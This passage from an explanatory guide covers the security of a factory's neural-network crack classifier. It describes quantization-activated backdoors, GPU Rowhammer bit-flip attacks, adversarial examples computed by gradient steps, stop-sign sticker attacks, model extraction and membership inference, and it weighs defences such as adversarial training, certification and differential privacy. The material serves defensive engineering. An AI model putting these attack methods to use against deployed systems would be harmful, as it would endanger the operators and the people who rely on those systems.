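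The paper also proves that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but all its gradients are zero. Fine-tuning would then leave the network unchanged, along with any backdoor in it. Engineers would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, so the result is more useful as an argument against relying on fine-tuning than as a practical way to hide a backdoor.

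### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If engineers cannot detect a backdoor, they may still be able to neutralise it. One method, suggested in the 2022 paper, is to add random noise to many copies of an input and average the classifier's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger. More noise also makes the classifier less accurate.

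In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that queries the suspect model on random inputs and combines the answers. It never queries the model on the suspicious input or anything close to it. They compare this approach to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, a user picks a random number, such as 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, and finally the sum of those two results. The random number cancels out, leaving 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the most common result over many random numbers is almost certainly correct. If someone has planted a fault at exactly 20 + 30, the user triggers it only through an unlucky choice of random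 number.

This works because addition has a known structure that relates the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for classifiers and other models if the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. A dishonest supplier cannot make this assumption false, because it is about the true labels and not the model. The proofs guarantee good accuracy on average, though not a correct answer for every input. They also guarantee that the answers are essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor.

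Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models. The disc factory could not rely on them yet, because there is no obvious reason why "cracked" should be close to a simple function of 40,000 pixels. Engineers who knew of such a function might not need a neural network to find the cracks.

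## What can change when the model is moved to the machine that runs it?

The engineers validate the classifier on the computer they used to train it. The computer beside the production line is usually smaller, so they run the network through a converter, a program that rewrites it for the new machine. The converter may round the weights and merge several calculations into one. The new machine may also use different code to decode and shrink the photographs, produce arithmetic errors, or return results too late.

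### Rounding to 256 values

During training, a weight usually takes up 32 bits. Small devices often work faster with 8-bit whole numbers, of which there are only 256. To convert a weight w, the converter divides it by a step size s and rounds the result:

q = round(w / s)

The device then uses q × s in place of w. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.437 becomes 44, which stands for 0.44. The error is at most half a step if the weight lies within the range that the 256 values cover.

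The signals between layers need rounding too, but their range depends on the input photographs. The engineers therefore run a few hundred sample photographs, called calibration data, through the network, and the converter uses the range of signals in each layer to choose its rounding step. If one very bright photograph doubles a layer's range, the step doubles as well, and faint signals lose detail.

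Most discs keep the same class after the move. If the last layer gives 1 for "cracked" and 2 for "sound", an error of 0.1 in each number does not change the class, but it can if the numbers are 1.46 and 1.54.

Rounding scores can also make a very low rejection threshold fail. If the device stores scores in 256 steps between 0 and 1, the smallest score above zero is about 0.4%. Suppose the factory rejects every disc with a crack probability above 0.1%. A disc that scored 0.15% on the original network scores zero on the device and passes.

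### The same accuracy with different verdicts

Developers usually accept a converted model if its accuracy matches the original's. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested whether this is enough. He converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with four widely used converters, then compared the answers one by one. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same answers as the original, so merging operations did no visible harm. The 8-bit conversions were different. These are some of the results for 7,854 photographs:

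| Network | Converter | Answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 points |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 points |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 points |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 points |

An accuracy check would catch the last two failures but not the first three. In the first row, about 320 answers changed. The conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy barely changed. The remaining changes replaced one wrong class with another. The choice of calibration data mattered almost as much as the rounding. Two versions of this network, built with different sets of 256 calibration pictures, disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs.

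Where accuracy held up, the changed answers were mostly ones that the original network had chosen by a narrow margin. The disc classifier has only two classes, so it may have fewer such cases than a network with 1,000, but they probably include many hairline cracks.

Rane used each converter's documented default method, and more careful settings would probably change fewer answers. He also ran the phone software on ordinary desktop processors.

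Even the same 8-bit file can give different answers on different chips. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compared embedded and automotive processors on 1,000 pictures. Two processors gave the same answer for all 1,000 when they used the same code for whole-number arithmetic, but for only 958 to 965 when they used different code. In *Physics at the Edge* (2026), a study of classifiers for neutrino data, one model lost 29.54 percentage points when the researchers converted it to whole-number arithmetic, even though they had trained it to allow for rounding.

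Many conversion faults produce an error message. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) found that 147 of the faults it identified (48.4%) occurred during conversion. In about 4% of these, the conversion seemed to succeed but produced a model that the developers did not expect.

### When the pictures arrive differently

A network can also receive different numbers from the same photograph. Cameras often compress pictures as JPEG files, which some programs decode with a faster, less exact calculation than others. Programs may also shrink pictures in different ways. The engineers might have trained the disc classifier on pictures shrunk by averaging, which left a hairline crack only 3 brightness levels darker than the metal. If the line's computer shrinks pictures by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest, the crack either vanishes or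 appears 60 levels darker, and the network was trained on neither kind of picture.

*SysNoise* (2023) measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose from such mismatches. The table compares ResNet-50 with MCUNet, a very small network for cheap devices.

| What differs from training | ResNet-50 | MCUNet |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG decoder, average | 0.98 points | 0.41 points |
| Resizing method, average | 0.75 points | 4.02 points |
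| Resizing method, worst case | 1.69 points | 9.31 points |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 points | 0.20 points |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.06 points | 0.04 points |
| All the mismatches tested together | 3.95 points | 9.97 points |

A mismatch can cause a larger loss when it is combined with others. In ResNet-50, 8-bit rounding caused a loss of 0.06 points on its own, but 1.09 points when the researchers combined it with other mismatches.

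The simplest remedy is to use the same decoding and resizing code in training and on the machine that runs the model. If this is impossible, engineers can vary the methods during training. A ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method scored between 72.1% and 76.6% when tested with six methods, while one trained with a random mixture scored between 75.8% and 76.4%.

Replacing the camera can have a similar effect. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) found that compression formats and the processing inside cameras led classifiers to label nearly identical pictures differently.

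### Backdoors that rounding switches on

Rounding errors are normally random in direction, so they largely cancel. Suppose 10,000 weights each carry a signal of 1 into a neuron, and rounding moves each weight by 0.0025. The neuron's total typically moves by 0.0025 × √10,000, or 0.25, if the directions are random, but by 25 if every weight moves the same way. An attacker who supplies the network can arrange the weights so that the errors add up to a chosen effect.

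Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained networks to behave normally until their weights were rounded. Rounding to 8 bits cut one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.2% to 10.0%, no better than guessing. A network of the same design trained without the attack stayed at 93.6%. The team also planted backdoors whose triggers worked 0.4% to 22% of the time before rounding and 94% to 100% afterwards. Engineers who search only the original network for a trigger may therefore miss the backdoor.

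The attacker doesn't need to control the conversion. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes backdoors that activate when a model is converted with the default settings of two common tools, TFLite and PyTorch Mobile. The attacker doesn't need to know the calibration pictures either. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), such attacks still succeeded more than 68% of the time on CIFAR-10 and more than 56% on traffic signs when the pictures came from a source unknown to the attacker.

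Hong and colleagues found that only retraining the whole network removed the effect consistently. Replacing just the last layer did not. A quicker defence, by Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, moves each weight a little against its rounding error and then rounds again:

new w = w − α × (rounded w − w)

With α = 1, the weight of 0.437 moves to 0.434 and rounds to 0.43 instead of 0.44. A weight of 0.439 moves to 0.438 and still rounds to 0.44. So the correction makes the weights with the largest rounding errors round the other way, which breaks up the attacker's pattern. In tests on image classifiers, it reduced the attacks' success to near zero with little loss of accuracy. It does not work against an attacker who has altered the rounding tool, and it does not remove a backdoor that is already active before rounding.

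The engineers should search both the original network and the rounded one for triggers. But rounding can also make existing detection methods less reliable, so a search that finds no triggers in the rounded network is weaker evidence of their absence than it seems. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) examines this problem.

### What one wrong bit can do

A sound network still gives wrong answers if the computer's memory changes its weights. How much harm a single wrong bit does depends on its position. A 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction F. Its value is normally

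± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F)

For 0.5, F is zero and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, E rises by 128 to 254, and the weight becomes

2^(254 − 127) = 2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10^38

If the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight flips, that weight can swamp every other signal in the network. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, a weight of 0.5 changes by about 0.00000006, which is too little to notice. An 8-bit weight limits the damage because flipping its highest bit changes it by only 128 steps. With a step of 0.01, that flip turns 0.44 into −0.84.

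Bits can flip by chance, for example because of radiation or low voltage. A random flip in a 32-bit weight has a one in 32 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit, so most are harmless. Error-correcting memory deals well with chance faults because it stores extra bits that let it correct one wrong bit in a small group and detect two, and independent faults rarely affect the same group.

Attackers can cause bit flips on purpose with a method called Rowhammer. Memory cells hold electric charge, and opening one row of cells disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The memory restores the charge many times a second, but a program that opens the same rows thousands of times before the next restoration can flip a bit in data it has no permission to change.

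Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor with GDDR6 memory. Error correction was off, and the attacker and victim took turns on the same processor. The team found eight bits they could flip, then moved the victim's network around in memory so that a vulnerable bit fell on a different weight in each of 50 attempts. With one of these bits, the worst attempt cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. Flips in a weight's fraction bits had almost no effect.

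These networks used 16-bit weights. The team found no flips in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, and no flips at all on two other processors, the A100 and the RTX 3080. Turning on error correction stopped the attack, but it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

Error correction no longer fully protects against bit flips. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more flips by concentrating the accesses on the rows next to the target. With error correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000. Each error stops every program on the processor until someone resets it. Three flips in one group can be worse, because the memory may "correct" the data to another wrong value without reporting an error. The team found one such case on the A6000 and used it to gain full control of the host computer. An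 attacker with that much control could replace the classifier. The attack caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 processors they tested, or on those with HBM or GDDR6X memory.

All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same processor. A hospital that rents a share of a graphics processor is therefore more exposed than a factory with its own computer and no outside software. The factory should still turn on error correction and watch the count of corrected errors, though an attacker can make that count unreliable. It can also regularly recalculate the hash of the weights in memory.

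### An answer that comes too late

Suppose a disc takes half a second to travel from the camera to a gate that can divert it. A correct verdict of "cracked" is useless if it takes 0.6 seconds. The average time is a poor measure of this risk, so the engineers need a limit on how long any verdict can take.

Such a limit is hard to establish for a graphics processor, which divides the work among many small units in an order decided by its own scheduler. Doran complains that the documentation is too incomplete to show how the scheduler behaves, although the main manufacturers usually offer interfaces for runtime safety guarantees under non-disclosure agreements. Sharing the processor makes delays more likely. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar note that common tools for sharing one give each program turns of 250 milliseconds by default. A classifier that waits for two other programs could use up the half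 second before it starts.

Doran timed 300 runs of a simple program that adds two lists of numbers on a graphics processor. The times varied, and one was extremely short. This is weak evidence about a disc classifier because the program was not a neural network, the times included work by a compiler on the host computer, and Doran expected inaccuracies from the measuring tool.

Three hundred runs are too few in any case. Even if none had been late, the engineers could only claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of answers are late. At 10,000 discs a day, that allows up to about 100 late answers a day.

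The factory can make late answers safe by having the gate divert every disc unless a verdict of "sound" arrives in time. A delay then means that a disc is rechecked, not that a crack is missed. The system must also match each verdict to the right disc, or a late "sound" could release the next disc.

### Two processors doing the same work

Engineers of safety systems often guard against computing faults with lockstep, in which two processors do the same work and a circuit or program compares them. In tightly coupled lockstep, the processors run the same instructions at the same moment, and the circuit or program compares every instruction they fetch and every value they read or write. Any difference triggers a reset. In loosely coupled lockstep, it compares only the results, such as the two scores for each disc.

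Doran expects loosely coupled lockstep to become normal for neural networks, because graphics processors are expensive to duplicate with tight coupling. In 2022 he described the research on it as inconclusive.

Healthy graphics processors can round differently, so the engineers have to either fix the order of the additions or tolerate small differences. Too wide a tolerance hides real faults. This is harder with two different chips. If their results differed as often as those of the processors in *Is INT8 Portable?* that used different arithmetic code, 350 to 420 discs a day would get different verdicts even if neither chip was faulty.

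Lockstep catches a fault that affects one processor, such as a flipped bit in its own memory or a faulty multiplier. If both processors read the weights from one shared memory, lockstep misses a flipped bit there because both use the same wrong weight. It also cannot detect errors in the model itself, since both processors run the same model. If the March inspector's labels trained the network to pass hairline cracks, both processors will classify discs with those cracks as sound. Only a different model or another kind of test could reveal the error.

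### What to test again on the line

The engineers need to repeat the tests with the final file on the final computer, with the camera and gate attached.

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Run stored camera files through the line's software and compare the shrunken pictures with those from development, pixel by pixel | Different decoding, resizing or colour conversion |
| Compare the two classifiers' verdicts disc by disc | Changes that cancel out in the accuracy |
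| Measure the miss rate again for each type of crack | Harm to a small but dangerous group |
| Search the rounded network for triggers | A backdoor that rounding switches on |
| Time the path from camera to gate for days, with every other program running | Late answers |
| Flip bits in memory and stop one processor on purpose | Whether the system notices and diverts the disc |

The engineers can reuse the original test's photographs of the 3,000 cracked discs to measure the miss rate, as long as they don't use those photographs to choose between converters.

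Comparing verdicts can start with a small set of pictures. Rane picked the 200 training pictures that the original network found hardest to decide. Each of the 40 image-classifier versions that altered 0.5% or more of the answers in the full test also changed at least one of these 200 answers, while the exact 32-bit conversions changed none. With 200 random pictures, the check missed about two of the 40. The disc factory should choose the discs closest to its own rejection threshold, which may be 1% rather than 50%. A changed verdict is a reason to run the full comparison, but finding no changes gives no assurance about backdoors.

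A new converter version, driver, camera or set of calibration photographs is a reason to repeat the tests. New calibration photographs can change the verdicts even if the weights and the converter stay the same. The factory should therefore store the calibration photographs with the training record and put a hash of the converted file next to the test results.

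## How can someone who controls only the inputs deceive or copy the classifier?

An attacker who cannot reach the photographs, the weights or the factory's computer may still be able to choose what the camera sees. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained classifier get it wrong. Other attackers send inputs only to study the answers, which can help them copy the classifier or learn about its training data.

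### Small changes that all push the same way

Let x be a photograph of a cracked disc and δ the changes to its pixels. The attacker's problem is:

choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, "cracked"; w)

where no pixel changes by more than ε

L is the training loss, so a high value means a low score for "cracked". The weights w are fixed, which makes this much easier than choosing poison. The limit ε is meant to keep the picture looking the same to a person. For small pictures, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the common limit of 8/255, or 8 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

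A very simple classifier shows why such small changes can matter. It takes 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. A positive total means "cracked". Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a certain cracked disc has a total of 0.5. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01, so together they lower it by

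10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The total falls to −0.5 and the disc passes, although no pixel has changed by more than three brightness levels. If the changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the total would typically move by only

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

Camera noise of the same size would therefore almost never change the classifier's decision, so testing with noisy photographs would not reveal the weakness. With 40,000 pixels and weights of the same size, the two figures would be 4.0 and 0.02.

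A deep network is not linear, but over a small enough change it behaves almost as if it were. Back-propagation can calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, just as it does for each weight. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the slopes again and repeats:

new δ = old δ + step size × sign of the slope, cut back to between −ε and ε

This method, projected gradient descent, often needs only a few steps.

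### Why are networks so sensitive?

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces academic work on adversarial examples against neural networks to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who described them in 2013. Attacks on simpler classifiers are older. By 2005, researchers had studied how spammers could get past a filter by adding harmless words to their emails.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small effects, added together as in the example above, are enough to explain it.

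A second explanation is that ordinary networks rely on correlations that are useful but brittle. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in support of this view. For example, cracked discs might tend to have a slightly different grain from sound ones. The grain would help the classifier on ordinary discs, but an attacker could alter it without touching the crack. This would also explain why robust networks are usually less accurate, since they give up such weak signals.

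A third explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features overlap, so each one slightly affects the others. If 50 unrelated features each leak 2% of their signal into the feature for cracks, an attacker who raises all 50 by 1 raises the crack signal by 1.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to adversarial examples rose and fell with the amount of superposition in very small networks, but was cautious about extending this to networks used in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they changed only robustness and found that superposition changed too, so their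 evidence that superposition is the cause is weaker for networks like this.

The three accounts may all be partly right, because the first describes how small effects add up, and the other two offer possible reasons why a network's slopes point in directions that mean nothing to a person.

### Attacking without the weights

Attackers who know the weights can calculate the slopes exactly. Others have to estimate them or guess.

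If the classifier returns its scores, an attacker can brighten one pixel slightly and see how the scores change. Repeating this for each of 40,000 pixels takes 40,001 queries per step, though better methods change many pixels at once. If the classifier returns only a verdict, the attacker can blend a picture that passes with one that fails, and repeatedly halve the range of blends in which the verdict changes. Ten halvings locate the change to within a thousandth of the distance between the pictures. From there, the attacker can search for passing pictures that look more and more like the cracked disc.

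The attacker can also practise on a substitute network and hope that the attack also works on the real classifier. Its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the classifier. As noted earlier, an attacker who has the public pre-trained weights behind a classifier does almost as well as one with full access. When the attacker's knowledge is less accurate, success rates fall to 33% or lower, in an experiment that Raff and colleagues cite.

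Researchers often measure the difficulty of such attacks by the number of queries, which can be misleading. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on models whose workings the attacker cannot see, argues for counting the attacker's computing time too. People's time also matters. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

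### Training on attacked pictures

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which attacks every training picture and teaches the network to classify the result correctly:

choose w to minimise the average over all pictures of [the largest L(x + δ, y; w) with δ within the limit]

Here y is the picture's label. The program has to attack each picture again as the weights change. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation, and robust networks also benefit from being larger and having more data. Raff and colleagues put the total computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training.

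RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table combines the benchmark's list from late 2020 with figures from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy networks lose when made robust.

| Classifier | Pictures | Limit per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
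|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Best listed in late 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best in Bunzel's study | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Average of 30 defended networks | ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

So even the best-defended network gets about a quarter of these small pictures wrong under attack. It combines adversarial training with a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that blocks small variations around each internal signal's average, which might otherwise carry an attacker's faint changes. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured the accuracy of one of the stronger networks as 75.0% on unaltered pictures and 53.6% under attack.

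Bunzel compared the defended networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 average is approximate because about half of the 186 networks in the study had to be compared with a related design. All the ImageNet matches were direct.

More computing will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million synthetic pictures. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there with current methods would take 25,000 graphics processors about 3,000 years. People also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures in a small test, because some of the changes made the original label wrong, as when a picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. Part of the remaining error is therefore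 a fault in the benchmark.

### What a certificate guarantees

AutoAttack can only show that four particular attacks failed. Certified methods prove that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict.

One approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than K × d. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In the linear example, K is √(10,000 × 0.01²), or 1. The disc's total was 0.5, so no change shorter than 0.5 could make it pass:

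safe distance = lead of the winning class / K

The attack above had a length of √(10,000 × 0.01²), also 1, so it was outside the guarantee.

In a deep network, the constants of the layers multiply. If ten layers can each double a difference, the bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the safe distance for the same lead shrinks to about 0.0005. Engineers therefore build layers that cannot enlarge a difference. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the certificate then takes only one ordinary run of the network. Another approach takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture, much like the noise method for neutralising backdoors. It works with ordinary networks, but it takes far more computing and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

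The certified distances are still short. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on nearly every measure. The exception is a network called AOL, which classifies 71.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its answers are both correct and certified for 64.0% of pictures at a distance of 36/255 and for 49.0% at 108/255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. That is about 12 times the shorter certified distance and four times the longer.

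A certificate also gives no guarantee against a sticker that covers part of the disc, because the change is too large. And a network can have a certificate even when its answer is wrong.

### Defences that failed under better attacks

Many defences have looked strong only because the attack used to test them was weak. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences relied on hiding useful slopes from the attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 more, although most of the developers had tried to design attacks against their own defence. RobustBench's list from late 2020 includes four published defences with accuracies of 0.00% to 1.35% under AutoAttack.

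Slopes can also vanish by accident. Suppose a network's raw outputs for a cracked disc are 20 for "cracked" and 0 for "sound". The score for "cracked" is then about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to exactly 1. The slope of the loss is the score minus 1, or zero, so the attack has no direction to move in and the network appears robust. An attack that works on the difference between the raw outputs avoids this problem.

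Raising the limit to 255/255 can expose such a test, because the attacker can then replace the entire picture and accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballot papers, one network still appeared 16% robust under this unlimited attack. The researchers concluded that the slopes were misleading and changed the attack.

More recent defences have had similar trouble. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. But the generator is also a neural network, so attackers can calculate slopes through the whole process and steer it towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. If a supplier tells the disc factory that its classifier is robust, the engineers should ask whether anyone designed an attack for that specific defence.

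### Stickers on stop signs

An attacker on the street cannot adjust individual pixels but can print a sticker. Its pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so attackers optimise it over many simulated views. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs.

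*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test so far. The team borrowed or rented four cars of popular makes from model years 2023 and 2024, put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove past them at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The stickers came from three published attacks, which the team rebuilt because nobody had released the code. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed a version of each attack on each of two publicly available networks. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign.

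Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three attempts, and the other 28 never did. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers. Three attempts are too few to measure one combination precisely, because an attack that works 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row. But since 28 of the 30 combinations failed every time, these attacks probably don't work well on most cars.

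Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. Three of the four cars still registered a sign that had been visible for one second and then hidden for a minute, and cleared it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of hiding the sign. Memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because one success is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of success at each of the ten moments has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of creating one.

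Memory cannot explain all the results, though. The only car without memory also resisted every attack, and the car that failed to detect the stop signs had memory.

The disc factory could use the same principle by photographing each disc from several angles and rejecting it if it looks cracked in any picture. An attacker would then need a sticker that fools the classifier from every angle, though the factory would also reject more undamaged discs.

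### Is robust training worth the cost?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies do not need robust models. They compare the expected cost of errors with and without one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost through robust training. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

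z = A × p

If a classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a company should accept a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This limit leaves out the extra cost of training.

Suppose the disc classifier is 98% accurate and robust training would lower its accuracy by 7.6 points, the average loss that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, robust training is worthwhile only if attackers alter at least 7.8% of the discs, or 776 a day. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much, the break-even point falls to about eight discs a day, or about ten if a quarter of the attacks still succeed against the robust model. The break-even point therefore depends much more on the cost of a successful attack than on the strength of the defence.

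Attackers also often have easier options. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of the scan. Similarly, a worker who wants to ship a cracked disc can move it from the reject bin to the pallet. The paper recommends cheaper measures, such as restricting who can submit inputs, retraining regularly and checking random predictions by hand. By the same calculation as for the miss rate, finding no tampering in 3,000 randomly chosen discs would show with 95% confidence that attackers altered fewer than ten a day.

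Raff and colleagues accept that robust methods are sometimes necessary. For example, researchers worked out how the antivirus program Cylance recognised harmless files. They then added text from such files to malicious ones, and Cylance let them through. Anyone could buy the program and study it at home, so restricting access was not an option.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attacks and found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had classified with low confidence. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a sample of the others used tricks known for decades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the claim that there is no concrete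 evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

Real systems also have several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The first layers of Facebook's spam detector are meant to block large-scale attacks, including repeated queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning layer.

This evidence has gaps. A page that completely fooled the phishing detector would have received a confident verdict, so it would not be in the sample. Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and a disc that passes because of a sticker may look like an ordinary miss. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

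Attackers can also deceive a classifier without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. This is slower than using gradients, but it searches for the same weaknesses.

The case for robustness is strongest where an error can kill someone. Safety engineers have to consider foreseeable malicious acts even if nobody has yet committed them, and an average attack rate doesn't reliably predict what happens after someone finds a method that works. In the test by Wang and colleagues, two stickers hid a stop sign from one car every time. Anyone can reach a stop sign, and thousands of cars may run the same software, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss this result just because the other 28 combinations failed. The case is weaker for the disc factory, because its line is behind a locked door and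 an ultrasonic test would catch a deceptive sticker more reliably than robust training.

### Copying the model and learning about its data

Model extraction means building a copy of a classifier from its outputs. For a two-class linear classifier that returns a score s, each query gives the attacker one equation, ln(s/(1 − s)) = w·x + b. A model with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 well-chosen queries reveal all of it. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues extracted a classifier of handwritten digits from Amazon's prediction service with 650 queries. For a deep network, the attacker usually trains a new network on the outputs. Raff and colleagues describe a copy of a translation service that matched the original, but note that it covered only one pair of languages and that copying them all would take more than 5,000 such attacks. A disc classifier has less of this protection because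 it has only one task. A copy also lets the attacker calculate slopes and prepare adversarial examples in private. The owner can slow the attacker by limiting the number of queries and returning only verdicts. A watermark, such as a few deliberately odd outputs that a copy would also learn, can help prove the theft.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can reveal, for example, that someone was a patient at a certain clinic. It works because networks are often more confident about examples they were trained on. In 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues attacked classifiers of shoppers' purchases built with commercial services. Their median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. Half of the tested records were members, so guessing would give 50%. The attack is less reliable when members are rarer. If only one record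 in 100 is a member and the attack is wrong about 6% of members and 6% of non-members, only about 14% of the records it identifies as members really are. The main defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^c. With c = 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%, certain that a record was in the data. Smaller values of c protect people better but need more noise, which lowers accuracy. Raff and colleagues list the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft among the organisations that have used differential privacy successfully.

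Model inversion reconstructs what the training data looked like. The attacker starts with a blank or random picture and changes its pixels to raise the score for one class, using the same slopes as an adversarial attack but with no limit on the size of the change. If each class is a person, the result can resemble that person's face. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues recovered faces from a recognition system this way, and the most skilled crowd workers could use them to pick the right person from a set of photographs up to 95% of the time. Returning only "match" or "no match" instead of a score makes the slopes much harder to estimate. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals about any one photograph, but it protects a person less if they appear in many. Inversion poses little risk to the disc factory, since the attacker would probably recover only a blurred average of many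 cracked discs.

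## What happens when the world stops resembling the training data?

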